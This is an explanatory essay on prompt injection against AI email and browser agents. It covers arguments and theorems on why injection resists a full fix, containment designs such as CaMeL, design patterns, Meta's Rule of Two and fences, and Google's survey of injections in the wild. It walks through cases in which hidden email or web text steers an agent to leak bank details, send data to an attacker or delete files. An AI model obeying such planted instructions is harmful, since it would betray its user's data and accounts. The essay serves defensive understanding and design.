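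If the vendor won't publish anything, the researcher can supply most of these lines in a post, including the tested versions and dates, the success rate and the settings that help. The post can also serve as the public reference that every CVE record needs. The line on known attacks has to stay blank, because only the vendor has the logs.

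## Why prompt injection is argued to be unsolved, and designs that contain it

According to the invented Larkmail advisory, the assistant's model can still follow instructions hidden in an email. The same is true today of any agent that reads strangers' mail, and many researchers expect it to stay true for as long as language models work the way they do now. They have a good case, but how much damage a stranger can do once the model follows such instructions depends on the rest of the system.

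### One stream of text

The usual argument goes like this:

1. A language model receives the user's request and the stranger's email as a single sequence of text.
2. It has learned from examples to treat the two differently, but no code enforces the difference, so it gets this right most of the time rather than always.
3. An attacker can keep trying new wordings until one works.
4. More training or a better filter makes the attacker's search longer but never brings the success rate to zero.

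David C made this case in a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. The post is mainly a warning to security staff who know SQL injection and expect a similar cure.

That cure is the parameterised query. The program sends the database a command with a gap in it, and separately sends the user's text to fill the gap. The database never interprets that text as a command, however cleverly an attacker words it.

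Language models offer no equivalent. A model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. The application can't keep the email away from the model either, because Dana wants the assistant to interpret it. David C therefore sees a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection. He suggests thinking of the model as a "confused deputy", a program with high privileges that an outsider tricks into using them on the outsider's behalf. Programmers can usually repair a confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable".

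Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, try to turn the argument into a theorem. A model first converts each token into a list of numbers, and the word "send" gets the same list in Dana's request as in the stranger's email. Later stages of the model mix in the surrounding text, so the model's internal state may hold good clues about who wrote what. The question is whether the clues can ever be perfect. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest possible error rate in telling them apart is

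½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two kinds of text produce identical patterns of internal states and 1 if the patterns never overlap. With a TV of 0.998, even the best possible detector would be wrong once in a thousand cases. It could be perfect only if there were no overlap at all.

The formula is standard statistics, and the overlap is obvious for single words. For the later stages, where the model decides what to do, Pant and colleagues assume that the patterns overlap. They fairly point out that published attacks fit this assumption, but it is most of what a sceptic would want them to prove. Their security property is also very strict, because it requires a model to make the same decision about a request however someone encodes it. A model that refused a harmless request in one spelling and accepted it in another would fail, even if nobody had hijacked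 it.

The last step of the informal argument is the weakest. Finite training can't guarantee that a model will resist infinitely many wordings, but a model without that guarantee may still be very hard to fool. People also receive instructions and data through the same eyes and ears. Dana wouldn't follow an instruction at the bottom of an invoice to forward bank details, and a model that understood her job well enough might not either. OpenAI has roughly this goal for its agents, which it wants people to trust like "a highly competent, security-aware colleague or friend".

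However, a model has to be much harder to fool than a careful employee to be as safe in practice, because anyone with an account can rehearse attacks on the same model Dana uses, whereas a thief has no copies of Dana to rehearse on.

### Who says it can't be solved

The large vendors mostly agree with the NCSC. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and compared it to scams and social engineering. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) calls it "a fundamental, unsolved weakness in all LLMs". Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that it isn't the kind of technical problem "you 'solve' and move on". Poireault (2026) reports in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* that OWASP's Ariel Fogel called it an "unresolved problem" at a London security conference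 in June.

Zenity goes further, claiming that the flaw is part of an agent's design and can't be patched away, but it sells protection that customers need only while the problem lasts. The vendors also have an interest in calling the flaw permanent, because that makes each new instance less embarrassing. The NCSC has neither motive, so its agreement is stronger evidence.

Claims that prompt injection can be solved are harder to find. mbgsec's *Agents Rule of Two* (November 2025), a comment on Meta's guidance, criticized some people at Anthropic and OpenAI for still saying it could be fixed. The closest to such a claim in 2026 is The Decoder's headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, which refers to a test in which no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios.

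Anthropic doesn't claim in the model's system card to have solved prompt injection. No attack succeeded in the 129 scenarios, but that result is for the whole product, in which auto mode checks what the model reads and does. Attacks on the model without those protections worked in 11 of the scenarios. Even zero successes in 129 scenarios is consistent with a true failure rate of up to 2.3% on similar ones. Rehberger's attack on auto mode in Claude Code, a different product, worked more than half the time.

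### What undecidability rules out

A stronger version of the argument is that a perfect filter is mathematically impossible. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) works out exactly when this is true.

A policy is decidable if some algorithm can always tell, in a finite time, whether an output breaks it. A ban on a particular phrase is decidable, but a ban on any program that would delete the user's files is not. If a command that deletes the files is added to the end of a program that deletes nothing, the new program deletes them only if the original one finishes running. A guard that judged all such programs correctly could therefore tell whether any program will finish, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

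Amer and colleagues prove that if a model can produce any finite text, a perfect guard exists exactly when the policy is decidable. If the policy is undecidable, every guard is wrong about infinitely many outputs, and a guard that blocks everything forbidden must also block infinitely many harmless outputs.

A guard could be wrong on infinitely many programs without Dana ever noticing, for example if it made mistakes only on programs more than a million pages long. Amer and colleagues stress that the theorem sets no minimum for the average error rate. If outputs have a maximum length, a perfect guard exists in principle, because someone could list every possible output with the correct verdict, but nobody could actually write such a list.

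*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves a limit on filters that have much less computing time than the model they protect. Under a standard kind of cryptographic assumption, an attacker can lock a harmful request inside a puzzle that the model has time to solve and the filter doesn't, so the filter can't reliably tell the locked request from an ordinary one. The proof constructs a model that solves such puzzles, so it doesn't show that every product on sale is vulnerable. But it does suggest that a small, fast detector is a weak defense for a large model.

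A safe system may still be possible. A filter has to predict the effects of a text, but a monitor only has to check each action before the agent takes it. Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor that sees every action, and can stop it, can perfectly enforce a ban on any listed set of actions. "Send no mail to an address Dana hasn't approved" is such a ban because ordinary code can compare the address with a list, but "Send no harmful mail" is not. The proof covers only enforcement, so the rule itself may still be a bad one, for instance if a thief controls an approved address.

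For email, the main obstacle is probably missing information about what the user wants, rather than undecidability. "Please send the signed form to Priya" is a reasonable request from Dana's manager but may be an attack if it comes from a stranger. Even a detector with unlimited computing power would need information about what Dana wants.

### One email task in CaMeL

Even if the model can't reliably ignore hostile text, the system around it can still limit what that text affects. CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich researchers published in 2025, is the best-known design of this kind. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, wrote that it broke with two and a half years of "alarmingly little progress".

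CaMeL uses two language models, an idea Willison had proposed in 2023. A privileged model plans the work and never reads untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. An interpreter between them, written in ordinary code, runs the plan and tracks where each piece of data came from. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes the mechanism in detail.

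Suppose Dana asks her AI assistant to send her colleague Priya the due date in the latest invoice email from Harlow, a supplier. A thief has taken over Harlow's account and hidden instructions in that email telling the assistant to forward Dana's bank details.

| Step | What happens | What the hidden text can change |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | The privileged model reads only Dana's request. It writes a short program: fetch the email, extract the date, send the date to Priya | Nothing |
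| Fetch | The interpreter fetches the email and tags its text as untrusted | Nothing |
| Extract | The quarantined model reads the email and returns a date | The date |
| Check | Before the message goes out, a policy written in code looks at the recipient, the content and their tags | Nothing, since Priya's address came from Dana |
| Send | The interpreter sends the date to Priya | Priya may get the wrong date |

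The quarantined model may well follow the thief's instructions, but it cannot search the mailbox or send anything. The privileged model can do both but never receives those instructions, so the bank details are not leaked.

The tags matter more if Dana asks the assistant to send Harlow a statement at the address given in the email. The plan is still correct, but the thief controls the address. With two separate models and no tags, the statement would go to the thief. In CaMeL, the tags mark the address as coming from untrusted text, so the interpreter can block the message or ask Dana to confirm it, according to TechSpot. If Harlow still controlled its account and the new address were genuine, blocking the message would stop a legitimate task. Asking Dana would bring back the problem of approval prompts that people don't read.

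CaMeL doesn't cover one risk in Dana's usual request, a summary of her new mail. The quarantined model writes the summary, and a hostile email can make the model include a false account number. Policies on outgoing mail don't apply, because the summary goes only to Dana.

### What CaMeL costs

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks and injections, with "comparable task performance". "Comparable" is too vague to plan around, since a company that gives an agent 1,000 tasks a week would hardly notice ten more failures but would notice a hundred.

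Peters-Gill, Semler and Bartsch (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, studied agents that delegate to other agents. They built an attack that succeeds even when every agent runs CaMeL, because one agent's untrusted data can reach the next agent looking like a trusted request. If Dana's assistant copied a supplier's words into its request to a payments agent, the payments agent would plan its work around them. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels.

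In one benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. On a different benchmark, average task success was 3.2 percentage points lower with multi-CaMeL than with CaMeL on each agent, according to EconoTimes' *Multi-CaMeL Records 0% Attack Success in AI Agent Benchmark* (2026). That loss may be worth accepting to remove the last 0.2%, because the 0.2% is an average over the benchmark's attacks. Someone who knows how the agents pass work to each other could choose the attack that gets through.

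CaMeL has other drawbacks that a success rate doesn't measure. The privileged model has to write its plan before the email is read, so CaMeL suits requests like "send Priya the due date" much better than ones like "deal with whatever came in overnight". Somebody also has to write the policies. CaMeL checks a policy only when the agent is about to use a tool, so an agent can work for an hour on a plan whose final step the policy forbids.

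CaMeLoT, by Nikolaou and colleagues, addresses this last problem by checking the whole plan before it runs. In one example, a security team requires approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. CaMeLoT searches every path through the plan for one that disconnects the computer without approval. It sends any such path back to the privileged model, which can add the missing step. CaMeLoT simplifies loops, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

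CaMeL's guarantees also depend on the language it writes plans in, a cut-down version of Python. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that features inherited from Python prevent strong guarantees about where information flows.

### Design patterns for narrower agents

CaMeL is one of six designs in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025), a guide by researchers from IBM, Google, ETH Zurich and several other organisations. The researchers doubt that an agent that can do any task will offer reliable guarantees while it relies on current language models, so they ask which useful agents people can build safely now. The designs share the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

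| Pattern | How it works | What a hostile email can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, but the agent can't summarise mail |
| Plan then execute | The model commits to a list of actions before it reads any mail | Change the content of a planned message |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each email and may return only something simple, such as yes or no | Get its own email sorted wrongly |
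| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, and another reads the mail and has none | Change the text that the second model returns |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program first, as in CaMeL | Change the values in the program, unless a policy stops it |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's prompt once it has served its purpose | Much the same as before, since this pattern targets hostile text in the prompt |

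The designs in this table gain security by giving up abilities. The action selector is immune because it never processes the data, so it would be useless to Dana. Map-reduce would work well for "which of these emails contain invoices?", where the worst an attacker could do is get a fake invoice onto the list, which a convincing fake could do without prompt injection.

Plan-then-execute doesn't stop an attacker from misusing steps that are already in the plan. Suppose Dana asks the agent to answer a stranger's email using information from her mailbox. The plan is to search the mailbox, write a reply and send it. If the stranger is an attacker, text hidden in the email can influence what the agent searches for and get it to hide the result in a reply that looks normal. The hijacked agent still follows the plan, because Dana's request already includes sending mail to the attacker.

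### Meta's Rule of Two

Few companies will rebuild an agent around CaMeL, and Meta offers them a simpler check. Under its Rule of Two, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy input.
- **B:** it has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- **C:** it can change things or communicate externally.

Meta's example is an email assistant with A, B and C, much like Dana's. The company could remove A by letting the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, B by running it in a test environment with no private data, or C by letting it write only to trusted recipients. For C, Meta also accepts having a person check each draft. Only removing C would leave Dana with a useful assistant.

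The Rule of Two is close to Willison's "lethal trifecta", but its condition C is broader because it includes changing something as well as sending data out. The rule therefore covers the risk of an agent deleting a mailbox even when it can't send any data out, which the trifecta doesn't.

An agent that needs all three properties may still run if a person approves its actions or something equally reliable checks them. This exception is the weakest part of the rule, since Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands that came up among routine ones. Meta also mentions users who confirm a warning blindly. It notes that following the rule doesn't prevent results of an injection that it considers less serious, such as misinformation in the agent's answer, though misinformation may be just as serious for a bookkeeper who pays invoices.

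The NCSC post also repeats a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model reads someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger isn't allowed to search Dana's mailbox, so an assistant that has just read a stranger's email shouldn't be allowed to either.

### A proof about taking tools away

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) proves that a rule of this kind works under stated conditions, and the proof was checked by computer. Defining a leak was difficult because some disclosures are part of the agent's job. If Dana tells her assistant to send her free hours to anyone who asks for a meeting, a stranger who gets them hasn't stolen anything. Dongol therefore compares the agent with an imaginary twin that has the same plan and limits but never obeys untrusted text. The agent is secure if an attacker can learn nothing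 from it that the twin wouldn't also reveal.

According to the main theorem, the agent is secure in this sense if its first reading of untrusted text immediately triggers a "fence", the permanent removal of every tool that an injection could use. If the fence goes up later, after the assistant has read the stranger's email but before it opens the bank details, the details are safe, but the stranger can still get anything the assistant already had in memory.

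Dongol also found a flaw in a common kind of approval. Suppose Dana approves a reply, and the system records this as permission to send one message. An injected instruction can make the agent use that permission first to send private data, and the system then blocks the reply Dana approved. To prevent this, the approval has to cover the exact recipient and text. Vendors could make this improvement with little effort and without changing their models.

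The proof assumes that each injection causes a single action and that the agent has a fixed plan before it reads anything untrusted. It doesn't cover injections that do damage without leaking data, or agents whose model chooses each action as it goes, which probably includes most browser agents. Dongol points out that an agent that can do nothing would pass the test, so a company has to measure completed tasks separately. For example, a fenced assistant could summarise Dana's mail but couldn't reply to any of it.

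Commercial advice is moving in the same direction. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) tells companies that a valid login doesn't determine which actions an agent may take, and that they need to keep its tasks within set limits.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

Nearly all the attacks in this field come from researchers. To find out what real attackers do, Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive with monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages. It searched for phrases typical of known injections, used its Gemini model to classify the purpose of each suspicious text, and had people check the results. The later steps were needed because most of the phrase matches were articles about prompt injection.

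Much of what remained was harmless or self-serving. Some site owners tried to make visiting assistants change their tone as a joke. Others tried to get certain facts into AI summaries, promote their own business or keep agents away, in one case by luring them to a page that never finishes loading. A small number of injections tried to steal data, and several tried to delete the files of anyone whose agent followed the instructions. Google judged these attacks crude and found little sign of the advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025.

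Google ran the search on several snapshots and found that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. At that pace, it would triple in a year. But Google published the percentage without the counts, so the rise could be from 25 pages to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000. The search also found only familiar wordings, and the archive leaves out most social media and all private email, which is where an attack on Dana would arrive.

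In its own search, the security firm Forcepoint found the same injection templates on several websites. It took this as a sign of organised tools rather than lone experimenters, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

All these figures count attempts. An injection on a web page does harm only if an agent reads it, follows it and has enough access to do damage, and a web archive can't show whether that happened. The malicious Cline release is closer to a case of real harm, but the public record doesn't establish that the thief used an injection.

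The lack of confirmed victims is mildly reassuring but may not last. Google expects the number and quality of attacks to grow, because agents have become more valuable targets and attackers can now automate their work.

### Three meanings of "solved"

People who disagree about whether prompt injection can be solved often have different things in mind.

**No injection succeeds.** In this sense of "solved", the model never follows a stranger's instructions. The argument from a single stream of text and most vendor statements are about this sense. Nobody has achieved it, and success would be hard to confirm because a test can cover only some of the possible attacks. It isn't impossible in principle, since a new kind of model that kept instructions and data apart internally would fall outside Pant and colleagues' theorem.

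**No injection causes serious harm.** Under this standard, the model may follow an attacker's instructions, but the system prevents any serious consequences. Companies can already get close to this with narrow agents, using CaMeL, a fence or a short list of permitted recipients. Deciding what counts as serious is difficult. A design that blocks every unauthorised message but lets a false account number into Dana's summary meets the standard only if Dana checks the number herself.

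**Losses stay tolerable.** Banks treat card fraud as a loss to keep within acceptable limits, and OpenAI's comparison of prompt injection to scams fits that approach. Suppose Dana's assistant reads 20 hostile emails a year, each has a 0.5% chance of working, and a successful one costs her firm $10,000. The expected loss is $1,000 a year, which the firm may accept if the assistant saves more than that. If thieves automate their attacks and send 200 emails a year, the expected loss rises to $10,000, even though each email is no more likely to work.

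A success rate alone can't show whether losses are tolerable, because losses also depend on how often attackers try and what they take. AI vendors don't appear to publish figures on either. Logs can help a firm detect attacks, since the NCSC expects attackers to need several attempts, and the failed ones may give them away. Under Anthropic's guidance, the customer is responsible for what Claude does in the browser, so a loss that looks small to the vendor may be ruinous for one customer. The NCSC suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.
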